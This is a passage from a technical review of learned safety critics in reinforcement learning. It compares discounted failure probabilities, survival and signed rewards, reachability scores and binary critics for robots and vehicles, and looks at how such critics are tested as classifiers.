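A discounted failure probability is low when failure is unlikely or far away. With γ = 0.9, certain failure in 30 steps scores 0.042, while a 5% chance of failure at the next step, with no risk afterwards, scores 0.045. The critic therefore ranks the certain failure as slightly safer than the small risk. With a threshold of 0.1, the classifier rejects certain failure 21 steps away but accepts it 22 steps away.

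SQRL's default settings give the critic a much shorter horizon. With γ at 0.7, certain failure seven steps away scores 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so it counts as safe. The car that is bound to hit a wall in 31 steps would score about 0.00002. This can still work for a robot whose falls develop within a few steps.

Small risks that recur at every step can also pass. If an agent has a 4.7% chance of failing at each step, its discounted risk with γ at 0.7 is

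0.7 × 0.047 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.953) ≈ 0.099

This is just below the threshold at every step, yet the agent would last only about 21 steps on average and would almost certainly fall during a 500-step run, the length used for the quadruped. The theorem for SQRL allows this because it limits only the discounted probability of falling, so an ε of 0.1 does not mean that the robot will fall in at most 10% of its runs. The quadruped fell far less often in the experiments, so its risk per step must have been much smaller than the threshold permits.

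Setting γ to 1 would remove the distortion but create other problems. If a safe state leads back to itself, the Bellman equation only requires that its score equal itself, so any score would satisfy it. Small risks also add up to near certainty over a long enough time. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that the probability of having stayed safe can never rise over time. With a risk of 0.1% per step, it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and to almost zero after 10,000. Without discounting or a time limit, every policy with a constant risk like this would score 1, even a careful one.

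The predictors in *Continue, Abort, or Fall* estimate the probability that no failure occurs within the next H steps, so a failure counts the same anywhere in that window. Discounting affects only training, where it gives more weight to errors about the near future. The weakness of this approach is that a state counts as perfectly safe when failure is certain but won't come until step H + 1.

Discounting leaves a score of exactly zero unchanged. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a related score, the chance of reaching a known safe region without breaking a constraint on the way, is above zero for the same states and actions with or without discounting. Discounting therefore distorts the classification only at thresholds other than zero. However, a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero for a safe action, so a practical classifier of failure risk needs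 a threshold above zero.

### Rewarding survival

Tan and colleagues give their agent a reward of 1 for each safe step until it fails. They train the critic with Q-learning, whose target uses the highest-scoring next action instead of the one the current policy would choose. The score therefore predicts survival under the best possible policy, which also matches the definition of a viable state. Once training has converged, early reckless actions no longer affect the score.

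An exact critic scores failed states 0, doomed states higher and viable states highest. If H is the longest time to an unavoidable failure, a threshold R separates viable from doomed states whenever

(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) < R ≤ 1/(1 − γ)

A learned critic makes errors. If no error is as large as e, the interval shrinks by e at each end, and a working threshold remains as long as

e < γ^H / (2(1 − γ))

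For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this gives the earlier tolerance of about 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues print about 47, which does not match their own condition. The bound is permissive only for systems that fail quickly, although they call it very permissive. The tolerance falls to 6.7 when H is 200 and to 0.33 when H is 500.

Within these limits, V − R is a control barrier function, which control engineers use to keep a system inside a safe region. Such a function must be negative in every failed state. From every state where it is zero or positive, some action must also keep it from shrinking by more than a fixed fraction in one step. An agent that checks only the next step can then stay safe forever, because the function never has to become negative.

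The theorem applies to deterministic systems. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for random systems. If a policy meets a requirement with probability 1, then under a suitable reward its value function contains a certificate, a function that proves the requirement holds. Experiments on models with a finite number of states confirmed this. The result does not cover a policy that meets its requirement only 99% of the time.

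### Good performance can hide a bad classifier

Tan and colleagues tested their critic on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The agent fails if the pole tilts by 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. They found that ordinary Q-learning did not produce good barrier functions, so they tried three changes:

- They bounded the critic's output so that it could only lie between 0 and 100, the range of the true values.
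- They sampled states from the failure set and trained the critic to give them a score of 0. A run ends as soon as the agent fails, so the agent never visits most of the failure set and cannot learn about it from experience.
- They started runs from a wider range of states, so that the critic learned about more than the few states a good policy visits.

The table gives averages over five training runs for three versions, all with the wider range of starting states. Validity is the share of sampled states that violate neither condition for a barrier function, where the function may shrink by at most 10% per step. Coverage is the share of sampled states that the critic calls safe. The return is the number of steps the agent balanced the pole, up to 500, and the Bellman error is the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

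| Bounded output | Trained on failed states | Return | Bellman error | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 493 | 2.43 | 48% | 77% |
| Yes | No | 500 | 2.09 | 75% | 48% |
| No | Yes | 465 | 0.96 | 60% | 60% |

The usual training curves would have given an engineer little reason to prefer the better classifier. The first two agents balanced the pole almost equally well, but one critic violated the barrier conditions in 52% of states and the other in 25%. The critic with the smallest Bellman error had only the second-highest validity.

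Combining bounded outputs with training on failed states worked best, with a validity of about 100%, although its coverage was lower than that of the ablated versions. Coverage fell when Tan and colleagues also removed the wider range of starting states. The plain critic reached 77% coverage partly by classifying unsafe states as safe, while a critic that classifies every state as unsafe has perfect validity and no coverage, so neither metric is enough on its own.

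Tan and colleagues then used the critics to screen another policy's actions over 100 runs. The critics with higher validity prevented more failures, and the version with both changes did best, though it did not make every run safe. Tan and colleagues explain that validity is an estimate from sampled states, not a proof.

Validity can also understate the number of false acceptances. Suppose a critic gives the same positive barrier value to 30 successive doomed states on the way to a wall, and a negative value only at impact. All 30 acceptances are wrong, but the first 29 states meet both conditions because the next state has the same value. Only the last state violates a condition, so validity along this path is about 97%. Coverage doesn't show how many viable states the critic rejects, since neither metric compares the critic's classifications with the true viability kernel.

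### Moving the threshold to zero

A signed safety reward, positive for safe steps and negative for failure, makes zero a natural threshold. Standard Q-learning can train a filter with this reward without a model of the system, and the filter accepts any action with a score of at least 0. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for each safe step and −1/(1 − γ) for failure. If failure is certain after k steps, the score is (1 − 2γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

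The next table compares this score with the other two when γ is 0.99 and all three describe the same policy.

| What follows the action | Discounted failure probability | Survival score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure, ever | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Certain failure in 10 steps | 0.904 | 9.6 | −80.9 |
| Certain failure in 69 steps | 0.500 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Certain failure in 200 steps | 0.134 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
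| Certain failure in 500 steps | 0.007 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| 50% chance of failure at the next step, otherwise none | 0.495 | 50.5 | 1.0 |

The survival score and the signed score both rescale the discounted failure probability, so all three rank actions by safety in the same order. A threshold of 0 on the signed score is equivalent to 50 on the survival score or 0.5 on the discounted failure probability. An action that is certain to lead to failure 69 steps later passes this threshold, and so does one with a 50% chance of immediate failure.

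With a larger penalty, a threshold of zero would reject later failures. To reject certain failure 200 steps away, the penalty has to exceed about 646 instead of 100, and for 500 steps it has to exceed about 15,100. But a larger penalty also widens the range of scores, so it does not make the critic's task easier. Even with the best threshold, the critic's errors must stay below γ^H/2 of the full range, which is 0.33% for H = 500 whatever the penalty.

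The signed score does have a useful interpretation as time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* proves that if an action of the filter's own policy scores Q, the expected time to failure is at least

log_γ((1 − Q(1 − γ))/2)

With γ at 0.99, a score of 0 guarantees an expected time to failure of at least 69 steps, and a score of 90 guarantees at least 298. A run can still fail immediately when the expected time is long. In the last row of the table, half of the runs fail at the next step, but the expected time is infinite because the other half never fail.

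The discount factor γ also determines how far ahead a threshold of zero can flag failure. A signed score of 0 means certain failure in about 34 steps when γ is 0.98 and about 138 steps when it is 0.995. In CartPole, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* found no significant difference in reward or failures between these settings, likely because a pole beyond saving falls quickly, so both give enough warning. The choice might matter more for a heavy vehicle on a slippery road, where a crash can become unavoidable much earlier.

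### Where to put the threshold

With the formula from Tan and colleagues, a designer can set the threshold without trial and error, but only if they know H and the size of the critic's errors. Tan and colleagues' own experiments used the middle of the scale, R = 50, and never set H explicitly. As the table implies, this choice assumes that every doomed state fails within 68 steps. If some doomed states take up to 200 steps to fail, the threshold has to be above 86.6 even for an exact critic.

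Srinivasan and colleagues tune ε and γ instead, which requires no knowledge of H. They tune them during pre-training because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe. A tuned threshold can partly compensate for a critic that is too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. But the threshold is tuned to the pre-training task, and the critic's errors may differ once the robot runs faster or the floor becomes less slippery.

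In the lava task, the threshold also controlled how much risk the agent took. The agent went the long way round the pits with ε at 0.05 and straight between them with ε at 0.2, consistently over several trials. Raising ε also shortens the warning time. At the task's listed discount of 0.65, the lower threshold rejects certain failure up to six steps ahead, and the higher one only up to three.

Some methods compare an action's score with those of the alternatives in the same state instead of with a fixed threshold. One such method, published by Karimpanal and colleagues in 2020, is examined by Doan, Le and Ta (2025) in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*. It builds a critic from the value functions of several related tasks, giving low scores to actions that are bad in all of them. An action counts as unsafe if it scores below the mean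 for its state.

This rule rejects at least one action in every state unless all the scores are equal, because some score must fall below the mean. If three harmless actions score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, the mean is about 0.987 and the rule rejects the third. The rule also accepts at least one action even when every action leads to disaster, because some score always reaches the mean. It only ranks the available actions, although its output looks like a judgment of whether each one is safe.

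Doan and colleagues measured the effect in three small grid worlds where an agent has to cross lava to reach a goal. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it receives a reward only at the goal. With the mean rule, which they applied 95% of the time, the agent had few accidents but never earned a reward. It stayed near its starting point because the rule interfered in almost every state.

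To address this, they check the state before the action. They train a second network to place images of safe and unsafe states far apart in an abstract space, and they store unsafe states that the agent has met. If the current state is far from a sample of the stored states, the agent can take the action its policy proposes. Otherwise the mean rule applies. In three training runs per method, this agent reached the goal and earned the highest reward in two of the three grids, although its results varied widely in the two harder ones. It entered lava more often than the agent with the mean rule alone, but much less often than agents without a safety check.

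The state check still needs a threshold, in this case a distance that Doan and colleagues set by hand. It also covers only the next step, because they call a state safe if no available action can lead directly to a violation. This is enough in the lava grids, where the agent can always avoid the lava by turning on the spot. But a car travelling at 100 km/h would count as safe 47 metres from a wall, even if it could no longer brake in time, because no single action could make it hit the wall at the next step.

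## Does it help to score the worst moment, or only yes or no?

A failure signal stays at 0 until the system fails, but engineers can often measure how close it is to failing, such as the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, uses such measurements to score a state by the worst moment still ahead. A second design ignores degrees of danger and labels each action 1 or 0. In both designs, the exact score gives the right label without a tuned threshold, but that score is hard to learn.

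### Scoring the smallest margin

The designer first chooses a safety margin g(s), a number that is positive in permitted states and negative in the failure set. A trajectory's score is the smallest margin along it, and a state's score is the highest one that any policy can achieve:

V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of g]

A positive score means that the state is viable. A negative score means that it has failed or is doomed.

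Suppose one trajectory has margins of 5, 3, 1, 4 and 6, and another has 5, 3, −1, 4 and 6. If the score is the smallest margin, the first is safe and scores 1, while the second fails and scores −1. Their sums, 19 and 17, barely differ. A third trajectory with a margin of 2 at every step adds up to only 10, although it stays further from danger than either. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) object that methods limiting a sum of costs let good steps make up for bad ones, so the limit does not keep every state safe.

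For the car 50 metres from the wall, the margin could be the distance to the wall. Braking immediately then scores 1.8, and holding speed for one more step scores below zero. The threshold is zero regardless of the task reward, and the designer doesn't need to know the right penalty or the longest time to failure.

A score based on distance may also suit neural networks better. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues first considered a critic that estimates how many steps a robot needs to reach a safe region, which is finite if the robot can recover and infinite if it has failed. A network's output changes smoothly, so it tends to spread the low numbers across the boundary between the two and rate unsafe states as safe. Distance changes gradually from one state to the next, so a network can represent it. They therefore trained a second critic on the worst margin and used the two critics together.

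Neighbouring scores must fit together, as with any value function:

V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s′)}

The maximum is over the available actions. The worst moment ahead is either now or later, and the agent can only influence what comes later. *CrossSafe* (2026), which works towards safety filters that transfer between robot bodies, starts from the same equation. Control engineers traditionally solve this equation on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning an approximate solution instead.

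### What discounting does to the sign

The exact equation, like the one for an undiscounted failure critic, does not determine the score of a safe state that leads back to itself. If the margin there is 2, the equation becomes V = min{2, V}. The correct score is 2, but any lower number, such as −50, also satisfies the equation, so training may never correct a wrong initial estimate.

Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor:

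V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(s′)}

Now 2 is the only solution for that state. In general, one full update shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. This property, called contraction, means that repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting point. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines this kind of score with task reward in a single update, explains that the discount is there because the update is not a contraction without it.

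The price is that the sign can be wrong. Consider a state with a margin of 2 that must fail in n steps. The margin stays at 2 until the failure, which counts as −1 and ends the run. The true score is −1, but the discounted score is

2 − 3γⁿ

Chen and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the run continues for another step, which explains the formula. The run reaches a failure n steps away with probability γⁿ and otherwise stops early, when the worst margin so far is still 2. The expected worst margin is therefore positive if the failure is far enough away.

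| γ | Time to certain failure at which the score turns positive |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 steps |
| 0.98 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 41 steps |
| 0.9999 | 4,055 steps |

In a deterministic system, discounting can only make a state look safer than it is. The discounted score mixes in the current margin, which is always at least as large as the worst margin ahead, so the score is never below its true value. At a threshold of zero, an exact discounted critic can accept unsafe states but never rejects safe ones.

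The size of the bias depends on the numbers the designer picks for the margin. If the margin before the failure is 10 instead of 2, the score is 10 − 11γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, this is positive even when the failure comes at the next step. With γ at 0.99, the doomed car 47 metres from the wall scores about 4.4 if the margin is in metres and a crash counts as −1. The score would be negative only if the crash counted as about −7 or worse. Discounting means the designer again has to decide how heavily to penalise failure, whereas without it only the sign of the margin affects the label.

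A higher threshold can compensate, but it can also reject safe systems. To reject certain failure 10 steps away with γ at 0.9, the threshold in the first example has to be above 0.95, which would also reject a system that stays forever at a safe margin of 0.9. Raising γ towards 1 during training removes the bias, but it also weakens the contraction that the discount was meant to provide.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, use a discount that preserves the sign. They multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time and take the smallest result. The doomed state in the example then scores −γⁿ, which is negative for every n. They prove that the corresponding update is still a contraction, and in their numerical tests the zero boundary agreed with that of a standard reachability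 solver. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also obtains an exact sign, but uses a running cost that adds up over time.

The sign-preserving discount makes it hard for a learned critic to tell a distant failure from none. Over an unlimited horizon, it shrinks even large positive margins to nothing, so every safe state scores exactly 0. The doomed state scores −γⁿ, which is the discounted failure probability with a minus sign and is just as hard for a network to distinguish from 0.

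### How much of the error comes from the discount

Chen and colleagues tested worst-margin critics on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot walking on flat ground, on slopes and stairs, and among moving obstacles. Random disturbances pushed the robot towards danger, and the critic had to predict whether it would fall or be hit. The labels are estimates because the researchers assumed that a robot safe at the end of a run would remain safe.

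Their own method replaces the one-step target. It compares the worst margin observed over a random number of steps, 100 on average at the main setting, with the critic's estimate for the state at the end of that stretch. The longer the stretch, the more often the method uses only the observed margins. This produces a contraction without the discount of Fisac and colleagues.

The table gives the share of states that the critic called safe although the robot went on to fail.

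| Training target | Flat ground | Rough ground | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, discounted | 49% | 60% | 60% |
| One step, without that discount | 47% | 60% | 60% |
| About 100 steps | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

Removing the discount made almost no difference, but using longer targets eliminated most of the false acceptances. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to the slow spread of warnings under one-step training. Their critics trained for only 2,000 updates, so the comparison shows how quickly each method learns rather than how well it could eventually perform. The discounted critic also gave only about 22% of the longest possible warning time, while the critic with long targets gave at least 98%.

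The advantage was smaller on a real robot. The critic with long targets accepted 20% of unsafe states as safe when people pushed the robot and 31% when they threw balls at it, compared with 45% and 72% for the discounted critic. A critic trained directly on the outcomes of complete simulated runs did little better than the one with long targets, at 20% and 23%, so part of the remaining error must have another cause. Chen and colleagues suspect noisy sensor readings, which make events far in the future harder to predict.

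### A critic that answers only yes or no

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, give up both the margin and the discount. Their critic b(s,a) is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one, and the exact labels satisfy

b(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s))·min b(s′,a′)

I(s) is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and the minimum is over the next action a′. An action is unsafe if the current state is in the failure set or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The SQRL target has nearly the same form, but it multiplies the last term by γ and uses the next action from the agent's policy instead of the safest one.

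Without a discount, the equation has many solutions. One of them labels every action unsafe, which is consistent but useless, because an action that leads only to unsafe actions is itself unsafe. No solution can label an unsafe action safe, because failed states always have the label 1 (unsafe) and the equation passes that label back to every state from which failure is unavoidable.

Castellano and colleagues prove that in every other solution, the states labelled safe form a set in which some policy can stay forever without failing. No state outside the set can safely reach it. An exact solution can therefore make false rejections but no false acceptances, the reverse of an exact discounted score. For example, if a robot could stay safe in either of two rooms with no door between them, a critic could reject one room entirely and still satisfy the equation. If the robot could get safely from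 its starting point in the first room to the second, a critic that accepted the second room would also have to accept that starting point.

This is why a few known safe examples help so much. Each one settles the label of every state that can reach it without failing. Castellano and colleagues take these examples from near a balanced position, or from runs of a policy they already trust. Training then proceeds as follows:

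1. The agent acts at random among the actions that the critic currently labels safe, and stores what happens.
2. The right-hand side of the equation gives a new label for each stored action. Those with a label of at least 0.5 join the unsafe examples.
3. The network trains on the safe and unsafe examples until it classifies all of them correctly.
4. The labels are out of date once the network has changed, so the algorithm computes them again and repeats the training until they agree with the network.

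In experiments, the safe examples made the network less likely to end up classifying everything as unsafe, but this has not been proved. The guarantee against false acceptances also requires the equation to hold in every state, while training checks it only in the stored states.

In the test, an agent had to keep a pendulum from falling past the horizontal by choosing among five torques. Over 10,000 training runs, the binary method failed far less often than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues. After training, the agent was almost perfectly safe when it chose at random among all the actions the binary method accepted. The discounted method matched this only with a threshold well above zero, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

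The discount probably explains little of this difference. Castellano and colleagues set γ to 0.9999 for the comparison, and runs lasted at most 200 steps, so the discount introduced little bias. The binary method also had the advantage of known safe examples, which their description of the other method does not mention, and the two agents explored differently. The experiment shows that a critic can learn without a discount. However, a pendulum's state consists of only an angle and a speed, and results may differ on harder systems.

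Yes-or-no labels leave out information that a safety filter can use. If every available action is unsafe, they all have the same label, so the filter has no basis for choosing the one that delays the failure or makes it less severe. With a worst-margin critic, the filter can still pick the action with the highest score.

### When outcomes are random

The binary critic assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. In a random system, almost every action has some chance of failure, so the critic's strict standard would rule out almost all of them.

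Averaging the worst margin over random outcomes can rank a risky action above a safe one. Suppose a negative margin means failure, and one action leads to a worst margin of 5 with a probability of 90% and −1 with a probability of 10%, while another always leads to a worst margin of 1. The first action ranks higher because its average is 4.4, although it fails one time in ten. A positive average therefore does not show that an action is safe, and it cannot be converted into a probability of failure without knowing the margins behind it.

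*EigenSafe* starts from the probability that the system is still safe after t steps. Because this probability usually sinks to zero in the long run, the paper looks at how fast it falls. After enough steps, it is approximately

P(still safe after t steps) ≈ c·φ(s)·μᵗ

Here c is a constant. The dominant eigenvalue μ is the long-run chance of surviving one more step, and it is the same for all starting states. The eigenfunction φ(s) measures how much safer one starting state is than another. If φ is 1 in one state and 0.6 in another, the agent's chance of long-term survival from the second is 60% of its chance from the first.

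The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.6 and otherwise moves elsewhere or stays put. The agent's chances of survival from three different starting cells differ at first but later fall at the same rate. The formula describes one particular policy and requires that the agent can get from any safe state to any other before failing.

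A threshold on φ alone cannot enforce a tolerance of, say, 5%, because the values are relative. Training scales them so that the highest is 1, even for a very unsafe policy. The eigenvalue μ measures how safe the policy is overall, and *EigenSafe* constrains it when training a policy. The scaling also rules out a critic that scores every action 0, which would satisfy the learning equation just as calling everything unsafe satisfies the binary one.

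In four simulated tasks, *EigenSafe* reports a better balance between reward and time without failure than three other methods, including one with a reachability critic. In a real-world test, a robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling. The critic learned from 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones. At each step, an imitation policy proposed 50 actions and the robot took one with a high safety score. The critic's score dropped when the arm had a poor grip, before any almonds fell.

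Taking the action with the tenth-highest score worked best over 20 trials per setting and beat a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. The highest-scoring action worked less well because it was more likely to be unlike anything in the data. According to the paper, the critic may fail to distinguish safe situations from those it has seldom seen.

### Learning the margin from images

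Outside a simulator, a robot often has only a camera image, not a list of positions and speeds. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that learned reachability scores have scaled to images but need many samples, which is a problem when each attempt could cause damage.

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built filters on vision models already trained on large image collections. The vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and a critic trained with the discounted equation scores the proposed action. If the score is too low, the filter switches to a policy that maximises the score. The researchers either froze the vision model or fine-tuned it along with the critic.

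The table shows results for the most consistent model, a compact version of DINOv2. Violations are the average number of failed states per run, over 50 runs.

| Task | Violations, no filter | Violations, frozen model | Violations, fine-tuned model | Success, no filter | Success, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl | 4.98 | 1.28 | 0.42 | 36% | 44% |
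| Car avoids two obstacles, seen from above | 8.18 | 4.96 | 0.60 | 98% | 98% |
| Car crosses a field of hazards, seen from the car | 61.06 | 48.62 | 30.68 | 100% | 26% |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons across all models and tasks. In the third task, it also reduced the car's progress, and the car still entered hazards often. A poor filter can also be worse than none. In the second task, the car committed more violations with four of the six filters that used frozen vision models than it did with no filter.

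Some of these errors arise in going from recognising a failure to predicting one. In the apple task, the simulator reported only whether the hand had touched the bowl, so Tabbara and colleagues first trained a classifier to supply the margin. After fine-tuning, the two vision models whose classifiers best matched the simulator's labels, both with correlations of 0.62, produced filters with 4.62 and 5.30 violations. The compact DINOv2 model had the lowest correlation, 0.45, but produced the best filter. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that using many image features dilutes the information relevant to safety and makes the reachability score harder to learn.

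Errors can also come from predicting the next image. Some of the filters scored the next latent state predicted by a network called a world model. In the apple task, this approach led to 1.86 violations with one vision model and 8.14 with another, whose predicted images were visibly worse.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) moved such a filter onto a real Unitree G1. The filter checks only the commanded walking and turning speeds and leaves the joints to an existing controller. Its margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 metre. Li trained versions with a camera, with LiDAR (a laser sensor that measures distances) and with both. In simulation, the robot crossed a reconstructed laboratory with up to two bins near its path. Li tested the real robot in ten arrangements with a bin in its way, before and after fine-tuning the filters on 157 recorded walks.

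| Filter | Simulation: success / collision | Real, before fine-tuning | Real, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% / 49% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Camera | 72% / 30% | 20% / 80% | 40% / 50% |
| LiDAR | 79% / 20% | 50% / 30% | 70% / 10% |
| Both | 79% / 18% | 60% / 20% | 80% / 10% |

The camera filter lost the most in the move to the real robot. With ten arrangements, a difference of 10 percentage points may come from a single run. The simulation figures are also approximate, since the success and collision rates without a filter add up to 104%, even though a run with a collision cannot count as a success by Li's definition. Adding a world model helped the camera filter slightly on the real robot after fine-tuning and made no difference to the success or collision rates of the other two filters.

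Li used a discount factor of 0.98 for fine-tuning. In the earlier example, this hides an inevitable failure 21 steps away, or 1.4 seconds at the 15 recordings per second used here. That is probably enough warning for a robot that walks at no more than half a metre per second, but it would not be for the car. The robot still came too close to the bins by the standard used in training, which counts anything under 1 metre from an obstacle's centre as failure. Even with both sensors, its closest approach averaged 0.84 metres in simulation and 0.68 metres in reality. Many of these runs probably avoided a collision only because Li had set the margin as wide as 1 metre.

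## How accurate are learned critics when tested as classifiers?

In three tests published in 2026, learned safety critics accepted between 1% and 26% of unsafe states or actions and rejected between 2% and 32% of safe ones. These figures do not show which critic is best, because the tests label actions differently and include different actions. A critic's rejections are also less reliable when unsafe actions are rare. If only 1 action in 100 is unsafe, a critic with error rates of 7% to 8% rejects more safe actions than unsafe ones.

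### What a fair test needs

Testing a critic as a classifier requires labels that do not come from the critic. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) compares its critic with an exact solution where the system has one. Otherwise, it runs the system from sampled states and records whether the system fails.

In these runs, a weak policy can fail from viable states, which the test then labels unsafe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that this can hide excess caution in the critic. If the policy fails from most of the states that the critic rejects, few of the rejections look wrong. A capable backup policy brings the labels closer to true viability. The runs are also finite, so the test counts a state as safe if the failure comes after the last step.

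A good agent rarely gets into danger, so its ordinary runs contain few unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues therefore pushed their humanoid towards danger at the start of every simulated run. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) tests a monitor for systems controlled by neural networks. The study sampled states along the boundary of the estimated safe region and repeated the test with the model's physical parameters varied by 5%. It found no unsafe states there and concluded that the estimated region was much smaller than the true one. The monitor must therefore reject some safe states, but testing only the boundary cannot show how many.

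A test also has to report both kinds of error. Here, the false acceptance rate is the share of unsafe actions that the critic accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of safe actions that it rejects. Papers use the term "false positive" for either error, depending on whether "positive" means safe or dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* uses "false negative" for an unsafe state classified as safe, but a few sentences later it seems to call the same error a false positive. Papers also use different denominators. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* defines its "false-safe rate" as the share of accepted states that fail, rather than the share of failing states that the critic accepts.

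Two critics are easiest to compare when they make one kind of error equally often. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a common way to do this. Researchers use held-out examples to raise each critic's threshold until its false positive rate falls to a fixed level, such as 0.1%, and then measure how much of the state space the critic still accepts. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* counts a region only if its failure rate is at most 1%, with a one in ten billion chance that this bound is wrong. If the threshold is fixed in advance, meeting this standard would take about 2,300 randomly chosen starting states with no failures.

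If the score is meant to be a probability, the test should also check its calibration. Among actions with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should lead to failure. A critic can rank actions perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it predicts half the true risk for every action, the ranking is still correct, but a threshold of 5% accepts actions with a true risk of up to 10%.

Episode return, average cost and training loss cannot replace testing a critic as a classifier. Return and cost depend on what the policy does, and a good policy may rarely propose an action that the critic would misjudge. Training loss measures how well the critic fits its training targets, which may themselves be wrong. In the CartPole experiment by Tan and colleagues, the best classifier had neither the highest return nor the lowest Bellman error.

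### Earlier warnings at the price of more false alarms

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a fixed number of steps. They combined the predictions of five networks into one score, giving more weight to the most pessimistic ones. For comparison, they trained their own version of SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots that labels only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe.

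Both predictors were tested while random pushes disturbed the robot. The table lists the paper's "false positives" as false acceptances and its "false negatives" as false rejections.

| Ground | Predictor | False acceptance | False rejection | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Receding-horizon critic | 8.0% | 7.4% | 30 steps |
| Flat | SafeFall | 16.8% | 1.6% | 12 steps |
| Rough | Receding-horizon critic | 17.6% | 6.1% | 25 steps |
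| Rough | SafeFall | 24.8% | 1.3% | 17 steps |

The receding-horizon critic missed fewer falls and warned earlier, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. At 50 steps per second, it warned about 0.6 seconds before a fall on flat ground, compared with 0.24 seconds for SafeFall. Ju and colleagues consider the extra false alarms worthwhile when a fall would have serious consequences.

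The table does not show which predictor better separates safe from unsafe states, because it gives results for each at only one threshold. A more cautious threshold would also reduce SafeFall's false acceptances. A fair comparison would require setting both predictors to the same false acceptance rate and then counting the false rejections.

Ju and colleagues trained their critic on flat ground, and its false acceptance rate more than doubled on rough ground. An error rate measured only on flat ground would have been far too low an estimate for rough ground.

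The error rates cover only the last five steps of each run, because SafeFall does not look further ahead. They therefore measure how well each predictor recognises a fall that is a tenth of a second away. The warning times are better evidence of prediction, although they count only the falls that each predictor detected.

The reported accuracy also doesn't fit the error rates. A critic that correctly classifies 92% of unsafe cases and 92.6% of safe ones must be at least 92% accurate overall, but the paper reports 62% accuracy on flat ground. Ju and colleagues say all three figures come from the last five steps, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The size of the error rates is so far uncertain, even if the critic does miss fewer falls than SafeFall.

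### A low average cost despite many errors

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method that learns from recorded behaviour. Its hazard critic predicts the worst future violation, and a score above zero means danger. At each step, the policy generates 16 possible actions. The agent takes the one with the highest predicted reward among those the critic classifies as safe. If the critic classifies none as safe, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard.

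The researchers recorded whether the critic had accepted each executed action and whether a violation followed at any later point in the run.

| Task | Steps | False acceptance | False rejection | Share of accepted steps that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 9.2% | 100% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 20.3% | 100% |
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
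| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |

The first two tasks had no violations, so the critic had no unsafe steps to accept. A critic that accepted every action would also have an undefined false acceptance rate and 100% in the last column. These 40,000 steps are evidence that the policy is safe, but do not show whether the critic can detect unsafe steps.

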